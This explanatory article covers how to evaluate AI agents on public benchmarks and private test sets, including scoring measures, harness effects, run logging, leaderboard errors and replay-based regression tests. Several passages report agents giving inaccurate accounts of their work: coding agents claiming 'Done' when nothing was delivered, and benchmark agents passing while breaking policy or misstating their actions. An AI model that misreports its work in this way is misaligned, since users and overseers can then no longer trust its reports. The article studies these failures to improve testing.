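# Testing AI agents on your own tasks compared with public benchmarks

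## What is an agent evaluation, and how do public and private ones differ?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools that the software around it provides, such as a web search, a command line or a shop's refund system. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it stops or reaches a limit. An agent evaluation tests how well the model and its software do a job together. In a public evaluation, many developers run their agents on the same set of tasks, and a leaderboard ranks the results. In a private one, a person or team writes tasks from their own work, keeps them unpublished and uses the results for their own decisions. Both kinds are still new. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, opened a draft guide for comment. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent methods as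 only beginning to emerge.

Marking an agent is harder than marking an answer. A marker can compare a quiz answer with a key, but an agent may take forty steps, and a mistake in the fourth can spoil the rest. An agent also changes files, bookings or account balances as it works. The tester has to inspect those changes and then undo them, because a leftover file can help or hinder the next attempt. Repeating the test may give a different result. Capable agents also find solutions that the writer of the test never considered. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes a flight-booking problem that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy, which served the customer better than the expected answer.

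### One refund, step by step

For example, a customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop allows refunds of up to $100, but only after the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. This request becomes a *task* once it has a fixed starting point (this customer, this order, this policy) and a criterion for success (one $40 refund on this order and no other change to the accounts). Each attempt at the task is a *trial*.

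In a typical trial, the agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity, reads the policy, calls the refund tool and writes a closing message saying the money is on its way. The *transcript*, also called a trace or trajectory, is the full record of the trial, including every model output, tool call and tool result. The *outcome* is the state the agent leaves behind, here the rows in the shop's database. A *grader* turns a transcript or an outcome into a score. It can be code, another model or a person.

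The trial uses two pieces of software with similar names. The *agent harness*, or scaffold, is the part of the agent that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, passes back the results of tool calls and controls when to retry. The *evaluation harness*, which is part of the test, sets up a fresh copy of the shop's database, starts the trial, records the transcript, applies the graders and adds up the scores.

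"Outcome" is a separate term because the agent's closing message may not match the database. For example, the refund tool might time out without issuing a refund, and the agent might still confirm one. Or the agent might refund a different order by the same customer. A grader that checks only the closing message will pass both trials.

Coding agents make this kind of mistake in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims from agents' reports by type, and overstated success is the largest group, with 235 claims or 69.3% of the total. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a branch and reported "Done". The pull request that the user wanted updated was tracking another branch, in another copy of the project, so nothing had reached it. (These figures describe what false reports consist of.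 They are no guide to how often agents write them.)

An agent can also break the rules and still leave the database correct. *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes a retail agent that handles returns and exchanges much like the shop's. To pass, an agent must leave the database identical to a goal state, and its messages must contain the figures the customer needs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, acknowledged that these checks are not sufficient, because an agent could break the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still score full marks. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases by checking whether agents followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, performed the actions they claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.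 Across the agents they tested, between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's recorded successes involved some violation. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the grading, so the exact share depends on its judgement, though the researchers also reviewed 131 cases by hand.

### Same agent, same task, different result

Run the kettle task four times and the agent may succeed three times. Whether that is good enough depends on how people will use it. A programmer who can run an agent several times and keep whichever patch passes the tests needs one success. A shop needs every customer's refund to go through. Two measures capture the difference. The older one, pass@k, comes from code generation and is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, read as "pass hat k", the chance that all k succeed. If each trial of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,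 then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

With a 75% success rate, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. The two measures are equal at k = 1, and the gap between them grows with each extra trial.

Nobody knows p in advance, so testers estimate both measures from n trials of each task, of which c succeeded, and average over the tasks:

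$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fractions give the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only failures, or only successes. An agent that passes the kettle task in six of eight trials has a pass^3 of 20/56, or about 36%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because with only two failures, every group of three trials includes at least one success.

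An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each average 75% on a set of refund tasks. Agent A always passes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75%. Agent B has a 75% chance of passing any task on each attempt, which gives the 98% and 42% above. The shop could send the cases that Agent A fails to a human colleague, but it couldn't do the same for Agent B, which might fail any case. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also draws this contrast.

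Real agents fall in between. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 four times on each retail task in *τ-bench*, and it succeeded in 79% of trials. It solved 58% of the tasks all four times (pass^4), 34% some of the time and 8% never, so it solved 92% at least once (pass@4). If its failures had been purely random, it would have solved only 39% of the tasks all four times, and nearly all of them at least once.

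Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. Part of their reliability score measures whether repeated trials of the same task give the same result. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of trials the agent passes. This is 1 when an agent always passes or always fails, and 0 when it does each half the time. Agent B, which passes each task 75% of the time, would get 0.25.

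### How a public benchmark works

SWE-bench is among the most popular benchmarks for coding agents. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers keep software projects, called repositories. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. A programmer who has a fix proposes it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python repositories. They selected merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

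In a trial, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it must edit the code without seeing the tests. The evaluation harness then runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else; a typical task has about 51 of these. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. For example, one issue reports that a function in an algebra library crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test calls the function on that expression and checks the result.

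Other hidden tests were less fair. One required the exact wording of a warning message that the original developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for such faults, with three people on each task. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of the three marked a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of them. It drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder, and this became the usual version for comparing agents.

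The SWE-bench leaderboard scores each entry by the percentage of tasks it resolves. The official site has two comparisons for the Verified set. The full board accepts any system, from a simple loop to one that makes several attempts and reviews them. The "bash only" view runs every model in the same minimal agent harness, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. That harness has changed over time, and results from versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable, according to the site.

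### What the score belongs to

A leaderboard row usually names a model, but the score also depends on the agent harness the model ran in. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which the company has archived because scores have saturated, lists some models under more than one harness. Codex is OpenAI's harness, and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

| Model | Agent harness | Tasks resolved | Cost per task | Time per task |
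|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |

Both models resolved fewer tasks in their makers' own harnesses, but the runs cost less than half as much and took about a quarter of the time, which a buyer who reads only the third column would miss.

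How much the harness matters is in dispute. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark of the same type, the scores of six leading models in one standard harness differed by at most 4.9 percentage points. Switching Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

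Comparisons like this one often rest on single runs, though, and scores also vary between runs of the same setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses and, as a control, repeated runs with the same model, harness and tasks. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the result of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same setup. No harness led consistently, but some pairings of model and harness showed large effects. OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another.

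Liu and Han's result weakens the idea that a good harness adds a fixed bonus to any model. There is still reason to disclose the harness, because if its effect depends on the model it is paired with, nobody can subtract that effect from a published score. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best harness for the same model can also change from one benchmark to the next. Settings and budgets affect scores too. In Liu and Han's study, trials that hit a limit on steps, time or output mostly failed, so a tester with a more generous limit could report a higher score for the same agent. A score therefore describes a model with a particular harness, settings and budget.

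### A test set of one's own

The team that runs the kettle shop could look up how agents do on the retail part of *τ-bench*, which has 115 tasks set in an invented shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In that shop, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The kettle shop has different rules, tools and standards for a good result, so the team might build a private test set. To do this, they would take past requests from their support queue, remove the customers' names, write down the correct final state of the database for each request and keep the collection to themselves.

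Public and private evaluations can work the same way. Jimenez and colleagues note that their method works on any Python repository, so a software company could build SWE-bench-style tasks from its own merged fixes. The two kinds differ in who picks the tasks, who can see them and which decision depends on the result. A public benchmark serves people who want to compare agents in general, such as researchers who track progress, developers who want to show an improvement and buyers who need a shortlist. A private test set serves someone who has to choose an agent for particular work and keep it working. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) similarly separates "frontier evals", which its researchers use to measure models across domains, from "contextual evals", which fit one organisation's product or workflow. OpenAI's internal teams have built dozens of contextual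 evals.

A team needs different tasks to keep an agent working than to choose one. Capability tests measure what an agent can do, and Anthropic advises starting with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate is low and has room to improve. For the shop, one such task might be a refund split between a gift card and a credit card. Regression tests, such as the plain $40 refund, check whether the agent still does what it did before, and their pass rate should stay close to 100%. *Agent Benchmarking and Evaluation*, a set of course notes, describes the purpose of a regression suite as answering the question "Did this release get worse?" The team reruns the suite after each change to the model, the instructions or the tools, and a drop in the pass rate means that something has probably broken.

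Tasks can move from one group to the other. Once the agent handles split refunds reliably, the team learns little more about the agent's capability from that task and can add it to the regression tests. Descript, a company whose agent edits video, runs separate suites for the two purposes.

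## What does a record of an agent run need to contain?

A regression suite compares today's trials with earlier ones, so a team has to save each trial's transcript, outcome, starting state, and every setting that could affect the agent. They need the transcript to understand why a trial failed, and both the transcript and the outcome to re-grade it with a new or corrected grader without running the agent again. They need the starting state and settings to repeat the trial.

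*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) lists what a reader would need to attempt a faithful rerun. The two researchers began the work after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite. The table below combines their list with what re-grading requires.

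| Part of the run | What to save | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name requested, name the provider returned, date, sampling settings | Providers can point an old name at a new model |
| Agent harness | Version, instructions, tool definitions, limits on steps, tokens and time | Each of these can change the score |
| Starting state | Task version, copy of the database or code, digest of the container image | A repeat has to begin from the same place |
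| Steps | Every model output, every tool call with its arguments and its result or error | These show where a trial went wrong |
| Final state | Changed rows or files, and how the trial ended | The agent's closing message may be false |
| Grading | Grader version, score and reasons, plus the model and rubric of any model grader | A new grader can change old scores |
| Time and cost | Duration, tokens by type, price on the day | Two agents with equal scores can differ greatly in cost |

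The container image is a packaged copy of the operating system and programs that a trial runs in. People usually refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", but its maintainers can later move the tag to a different image. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so it changes whenever the image does.

Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that a run can be reproduced, because model outputs vary between runs and the provider may withdraw the model. Re-grading a saved run avoids both problems, since it needs only the saved files and a working grader.

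### A record of one step

Here is one step from a trial of the kettle refund. The agent has called the refund tool, and the tool has timed out.

```json
{
  "trial_id": "cracked-kettle-03",
  "step": 4,
  "produced_by": "agent",
  "started_at": "2026-12-01T10:14:07Z",
  "gen_ai.request.model": "example-model",
  "gen_ai.response.model": "example-model-2026-11-14",
  "gen_ai.request.temperature": 1.0,
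  "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens": 6120,
  "gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens": 5400,
  "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens": 85,
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "issue_refund",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"order": "A1042", "amount_usd": 40},
  "error.type": "timeout",
  "duration_ms": 31200,
  "cost_usd": 0.006
}
```

The error appears in place of the tool's result. The payment may still have gone through before the timeout, so the team has to check the final state of the database.

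The field names that start with "gen_ai", along with "error.type", come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The shop defined the other fields itself. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software. A span is a timed record of one operation, and linked spans form a trace. The example combines the model call and the tool call to save space. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, they would be separate spans.

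Two systems can use the same name for a count but calculate it differently. In the example, 5,400 of the 6,120 input tokens came from a cache of text that the provider had already processed. OpenTelemetry includes cached tokens in the input total, whereas Anthropic lists them separately. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) found in *Rollout Cards* that the two conventions can make token counts for the same call differ by a factor of two.

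The names are also unsettled. Version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and later versions added fields for cached and reasoning tokens, according to Greptime (2026). In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked as in development there, with no official release by 21 August. The example uses names from before the move. A team that adopts the conventions should save the version number with each record.

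### Session logs, traces and evaluation logs

Coding agents already keep records of their work. Claude Code saves each session on the user's computer as a text file with one JSON entry per line, and Willison (2025) had accumulated 379 MB of them. Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, so anyone who wants to turn old sessions into tests has to extend that period or copy the files. Codex keeps similar files, in which lin-guanguo documents an entry with the program's version, instructions, model provider and code commit, and separate entries for messages, tool calls and tool results. A session log doesn't include the state of outside systems, so the kettle shop would still have to save its own database before and after each trial.

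Teams usually monitor an agent in service with instrumented traces. In Claude Code, each user prompt starts a span, and the model and tool calls that follow are recorded as spans nested under it. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A trace with default settings might therefore show that the agent called the refund tool and how long the call took, but not how much it tried to refund.

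Traces can be incomplete even with content capture turned on. Anthropic documents that Claude Code cuts values at 60 KB by default and writes no tool-output event when a tool call raises an error. Codex's export, which users have to switch on, includes only a snippet of each tool's output, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. A team that plans to re-grade runs should check that its traces contain everything the grader reads, or keep the full session logs as well.

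An evaluation log records the test as well as the agent's run. Inspect, an open-source evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for each set of tasks it runs. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log includes the configuration, token use, any error, and the input, output, target and score for each task. It also includes a status that shows whether the evaluation finished or crashed halfway. By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, but it has an option to save them for every call.

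Inspect can export the configuration from a log and use it to run the evaluation again. It also lets a person correct a score after the run. The log records the original score, the new one, who changed it and why. Inspect then recalculates the totals. This is useful for a private test set when, for example, a colleague finds that a model grader misread a refund policy.

### Secrets and personal data

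A full transcript can contain a customer's address or a password that the agent came across. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's transcripts are plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. If a tool reads a credential from a file or a command prints one, the credential ends up in the transcript. Claude Code users can shorten the retention period, turn off transcripts or block the agent from reading credential files. Codex can filter out environment variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before it starts another program, which stops that program from printing them. The filter checks only names, so it would miss a password in a variable whose name contains none of those words.

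Redaction works best before storage, because unredacted backups and exported copies may remain after someone redacts the original. OpenTelemetry allows for a hook, which is code the team writes that can change messages before they enter the trace. An address may appear in a tool's result and again in the next message to the model, so the team has to redact both. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

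Careless redaction can make a test impossible to grade correctly. Suppose a grader checks that the name the customer gave matches the name on the order. If the team replaces every name with "[removed]", the grader can no longer tell whether they match. Replacing each person's name with a consistent label, such as "customer_17", preserves the comparison, but the team then needs to protect the key that links labels to names. Masters and colleagues propose that each record list which fields its publisher left out and why, so that a later reader doesn't mistake a redaction for something the agent failed to do.

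### How much do benchmark papers disclose?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used their list to score twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. Eight covered agent benchmarks, and four covered older static benchmarks, in which a model answers a question or writes a short program. They scored each paper in five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Field | Agent benchmarks, mean | Static benchmarks, mean |
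|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity (version, subset, grader) | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost reporting | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models, and none gave a digest for its environment. The harness field, which static benchmarks don't have, doesn't lower the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest it does. In their figures, the agent papers average 0.36 on the other four fields, so leaving out the harness would slightly widen the gap with static benchmarks.

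One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass, and some scores look inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper lost marks for not naming the software that ran its open model, while the AgentBench paper got full marks for inference settings despite the same omission. The audit's text lists a score of 0.5 for benchmark identity for all eight agent papers, but its table lists 1 for AgentBench. The zero for cost was also a close call, because AgentBench did report its number of model calls. For two other papers, the auditor had only the abstract and the project's code page. The means are therefore rough, and they cover papers that introduced benchmarks, not the many later papers that report scores on them.

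The software that produces scores has similar gaps. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Some counted these runs as ordinary failures, but more dropped them without showing how many. The researchers also re-graded saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the scoring rule moved results by up to 20.9 percentage points. On *τ-bench*, changing the grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

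### When the test itself goes wrong

Disclosure helps only if the record is correct. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rechecked two public leaderboards using their published files, without running any agents. They were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents through a shared evaluation harness, and the leaderboard for *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*. Liu found four kinds of error, all of which had produced believable numbers.

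Ungraded conversations had the largest effect on HAL's results. HAL had run nine models on *τ-bench*'s airline tasks in two agent harnesses, Tool-Calling, which is specific to the benchmark, and Generalist, which is not. On 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing data, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. That gap may overstate how much accuracy a general-purpose agent loses, because *τ-bench* runs its grader only when a conversation formally ends. A conversation ends when the agent calls a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a final message and exited without either, and HAL recorded those trials as failures. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's trials and only 51% of Generalist's.

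Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and graded every trial under the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, which tied it with Tool-Calling overall. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, which the benchmark passes if the database is unchanged, even if the agent did nothing. Tool-Calling had already benefited from this rule. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist still rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passed trials. Generalist still scored lower than Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, compared with eight before, but each model had only 40 to 82 Generalist trials, too few to tell whether the small remaining gaps were real.

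HAL's cost column had a different fault. When a model call passed through a software wrapper on its way to the provider, the tracing library created one span for the wrapper and another beneath it for the provider call. Both spans contained the same token count, and HAL added them together. This exactly doubled the token count in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 correct. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some runs, it made some agents look more expensive than others that had cost just as much.

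The transcripts also mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. To work out the correct final database, *τ-bench* runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and that environment adds every action to a single list. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the record contained the complete correct solution even though the agent had called no tools. These actions are hard to remove because they usually come at the end, but some appear in the middle. Liu's first audit missed 73 Generalist trials for this reason.

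Re-grading old trials on *τ²-bench* changed their scores, sometimes for good reasons. A correct and announced fix to the banking grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed the results of 77 of 800 trials and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. The release notes listed these criteria but had no warning that old and new scores might not be comparable.

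In the telecom tasks, the re-grading itself failed. Some of these tasks use a "solo" mode, in which the agent also operates the customer's tools. The re-grading command detected this mode by looking for one agent's name, so it missed the mode in four files from a closely related agent and rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools. Every call to those tools returned "not found". The command issued warnings but still printed scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low.

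HAL's maintainers reproduced all three of the errors on their leaderboard and posted notes about them within five weeks of Liu's report. The archived figures had not changed as of 3 November 2026. Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the study can't establish how common such errors are. They may also occur elsewhere, because many evaluation harnesses wait for a formal ending, trace calls in layers and reuse old results after a grader changes.

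### Checks for a private test set

A private test set can have the same faults, and no outsider will recheck it. Liu proposes several low-effort checks that the kettle shop could adopt.

The most useful is to report the share of trials that reached the grader. Suppose the shop runs 240 trials, of which the grader passes 150, fails 30 and never sees 60. If the software counts the missing trials as failures, the pass rate is 62.5%. If it drops them, the rate is 83.3%. With n trials, g of them graded and s passed, the share that would have passed under full grading lies between

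$$\frac{s}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+n-g}{n},$$

or between 62.5% and 87.5% here. That range is too wide for most decisions, so the shop should grade the missing trials from their saved final states before comparing agents.

To check costs, Liu recommends adding up only the top span of each call, or using the provider's response ID to remove duplicates. The software should also print the ratio of the total for all spans to the total for top spans, because a ratio of exactly two is a sign of double counting. The shop can also compare its total with the provider's invoice.

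Every action should have a label for who produced it, like the "produced_by" field in the example record. The grader should run its reference solution on a separate copy of the database. Otherwise, someone who reads the transcripts to learn how the agent handles refunds may mistake the grader's actions for the agent's.

Before re-grading with a new grader, the shop should run the old one on the saved records. If it doesn't reproduce the old scores, the problem lies in the records or in how the software rebuilds the environment. Liu ran this check on HAL's files and reproduced the recorded result for all 1,951 graded trials. Once the scores match, the shop can apply the new grader, list every task whose result changed and read those transcripts. Liu also recommends that re-grading stop with an error when too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original, which would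 have caught the telecom failure.

The shop should keep both sets of scores, each with its grader version. It should also keep a list of known errors, such as the grader ignoring partial refunds before 3 December. The list should be in the same folder as the records, so that a colleague who copies the folder gets both.

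## Can a recorded run be replayed to test a change?

A saved run can test some changes to an agent but not others, depending on how much of the run the team repeats from the record and how much it runs again. Re-grading the saved run can only test a new grader. To test a change to the agent itself, the team can choose among four operations.

| Operation | What comes from the record | What runs live | Question it can answer |
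|---|---|---|---|
| Running again from scratch | The task and its starting state | Everything else | How does the agent do on this task now? |
| Full replay | Every model and tool output | Only the code that connects them | What happened, and does the connecting code still work? |
| Cut-point replay | The outputs of chosen steps | The other steps, with new code | How does the new code handle this recorded decision? |
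| Forked run | The history and environment up to a chosen step | Everything after that step | What would this agent, or another model, do from here? |

Suppose the kettle agent once refunded $90 for a $40 kettle, and the shop has since changed its refund tool to reject any amount above the order's price. If the team runs the task again from scratch, the agent will probably submit $40 this time, which wouldn't test the new check. Full replay doesn't test it either, because it returns the old tool's recorded result without running the new tool. In a cut-point replay, the recorded $90 request goes to the new tool, and the team can see whether the tool rejects it. For a forked run, the team restores the conversation and the database to the moment before the request and lets an agent continue from there. This could show whether a newer model submits the right amount.

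### Why running again may not repeat a failure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every candidate. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same request often produces different replies even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the token with the highest score and so should give the same reply each time.

The main cause is rounding, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding the 0.1. A model provider's server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects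 the order in which it adds numbers, so other customers' traffic can slightly shift a token's score. When two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

Thinking Machines sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the server's arithmetic routines to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the new routines took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. They also have to run on the server, so a customer who rents a model from a provider can't install them.

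Batches are only one source of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that even when requests were sent one at a time, which kept batch size constant, output could still change if the server reused stored work from an earlier request. With that cache off, replies repeated exactly. The number and type of graphics processors can also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worst in reasoning models, because they write out long chains of thought over which an early difference can grow.

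An agent adds more sources of variation, since each reply determines the next tool call and the tools may return different results. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured the combined effect on 536 failed runs of web tasks by multi-agent systems. They reran each task three times at temperature zero. A rerun reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns did so for only 41% of the failures. They then replayed the recorded model and tool results up to the step where the failure began, and let the system continue live from there. This raised the two figures to 81% and 52%. The gain was largest where the most recorded steps could be reused. Some of the remaining variation came from the web. In one case, Wikipedia had answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because there had been too many requests.

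A team that fixes a bug, reruns the task and sees it pass may have been lucky. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing the agents, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. (These systems rarely succeeded in the first place, so many of the 54 successes were probably lucky too.) A rerun can also pass while the original fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the system had failed because it couldn't extract the weather data from the web pages. In one rerun, the system still had no data, but it guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

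### Chronicle and the $190,000 trade

Cut-point replay removes random variation from the part of the run that led to the failure. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name for turning a recorded failure into a regression test.

To use Chronicle, a programmer first marks the agent's *boundaries*, the points where it calls a model, calls a tool or decides where to go next. Marking each one takes one line of code. Whenever the agent reaches a boundary, Chronicle records a *crossing*. It labels each crossing with a name and a number, so three model calls in a loop become agent 1, agent 2 and agent 3. For each crossing, it saves an *envelope* that holds the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It removes secrets before saving, and nothing can change an envelope afterwards.

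For a replay, the programmer chooses which crossings to run live. Chronicle *stubs* the rest, returning their saved outputs without running them. The first call to a stubbed boundary gets the first envelope under that name, the second call gets the second, and so on. If the new code makes an extra call or drops one, the call count no longer matches the recording and the replay stops with an error, so the team knows to record the run again. A tool without this check might return the wrong output and let the test pass.

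AI Engineer's *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), an account of a talk by Chawla and Koul, describes an example incident involving a stockbroker's agent. A customer asks to sell about $1,000 of stock, which is roughly five shares at $190 each. The model copies 1000 into the order's quantity field, which counts shares, and the tool sells 1,000 shares for $190,000. The broker's system reports success in 30 milliseconds. Nothing raises an alert, because 1000 is a valid quantity.

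The record shows that the model confused dollars with shares. The tool received a quantity of 1000, which the model had already written in the call before it. The team can't guarantee that the model won't repeat this mistake, so it adds a check to the tool that blocks orders above a certain dollar value, then tests the change.

| Crossing | In the original run | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | The model requests a sale of 1,000 shares | Chronicle returns the same request from the record |
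| place_order 1 | The tool sells the shares for $190,000 | The new tool runs live and blocks the order |
| agent 2 | The model writes a closing reply | The model runs live and writes a new reply |

An assertion at the end checks that the tool blocked the order and sold nothing. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. If the team had stubbed all three crossings, the replay would have returned the tool's saved result regardless of changes to its code, so the test would have failed with both versions.

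Such a test is also narrow. In this example, it shows only that the new tool blocks this order. The model may still fail to convert dollars into shares, and the customer who wanted to sell $1,000 of stock still hasn't sold any. If the shares had cost $2 each, the same mistake would have sold $2,000 of stock, which might be under the limit.

### How well Chronicle's tests work

Chawla and Koul built six incidents of this kind. In the five besides the trade, an agent refunds an amount taken from an order number, pays an invoice in the wrong currency, emails too many people, pays into a substituted account or deletes a production file. In all six, the test failed with the faulty tool, passed with the repaired one and still passed after a harmless edit. When every boundary was stubbed, the test failed for all three versions in all six incidents.

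They then checked whether the tests would detect new faults in the repaired tools. A standard method is to make many small changes to the code automatically, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Each changed version is a *mutant*, and a test *kills* it if the result differs from the result on the unchanged code. The cut-point tests killed 51 of 192 mutants. Tests that stubbed every boundary killed none because they never run the tool.

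Of the 141 surviving mutants, 110 made no difference to the recorded order, because the changed code either never ran or gave the same decision. For example, "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" give the same answer for a $190,000 order unless the limit is exactly $190,000. The other 31 changed details that the assertion did not check, such as a status label, but still blocked the action. The tests therefore killed 51 of the 82 mutants (62%) that changed any part of the result for the recorded input, and no survivor let the original mistake through. A team that wants to test the limit itself needs more inputs than one incident provides.

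The evaluation is small and favourable to the tool. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and assertions together. Each incident has only three steps, with none of the loops and retries that make real failures hard to reproduce. Fixed code stands in for the models, so the study shows that the mechanism works but not how well it works with a live model. The tool's speed is more certain. Recording added about 23 microseconds per crossing, and all six tests together ran in under four milliseconds, which makes it practical to run them after every code change.

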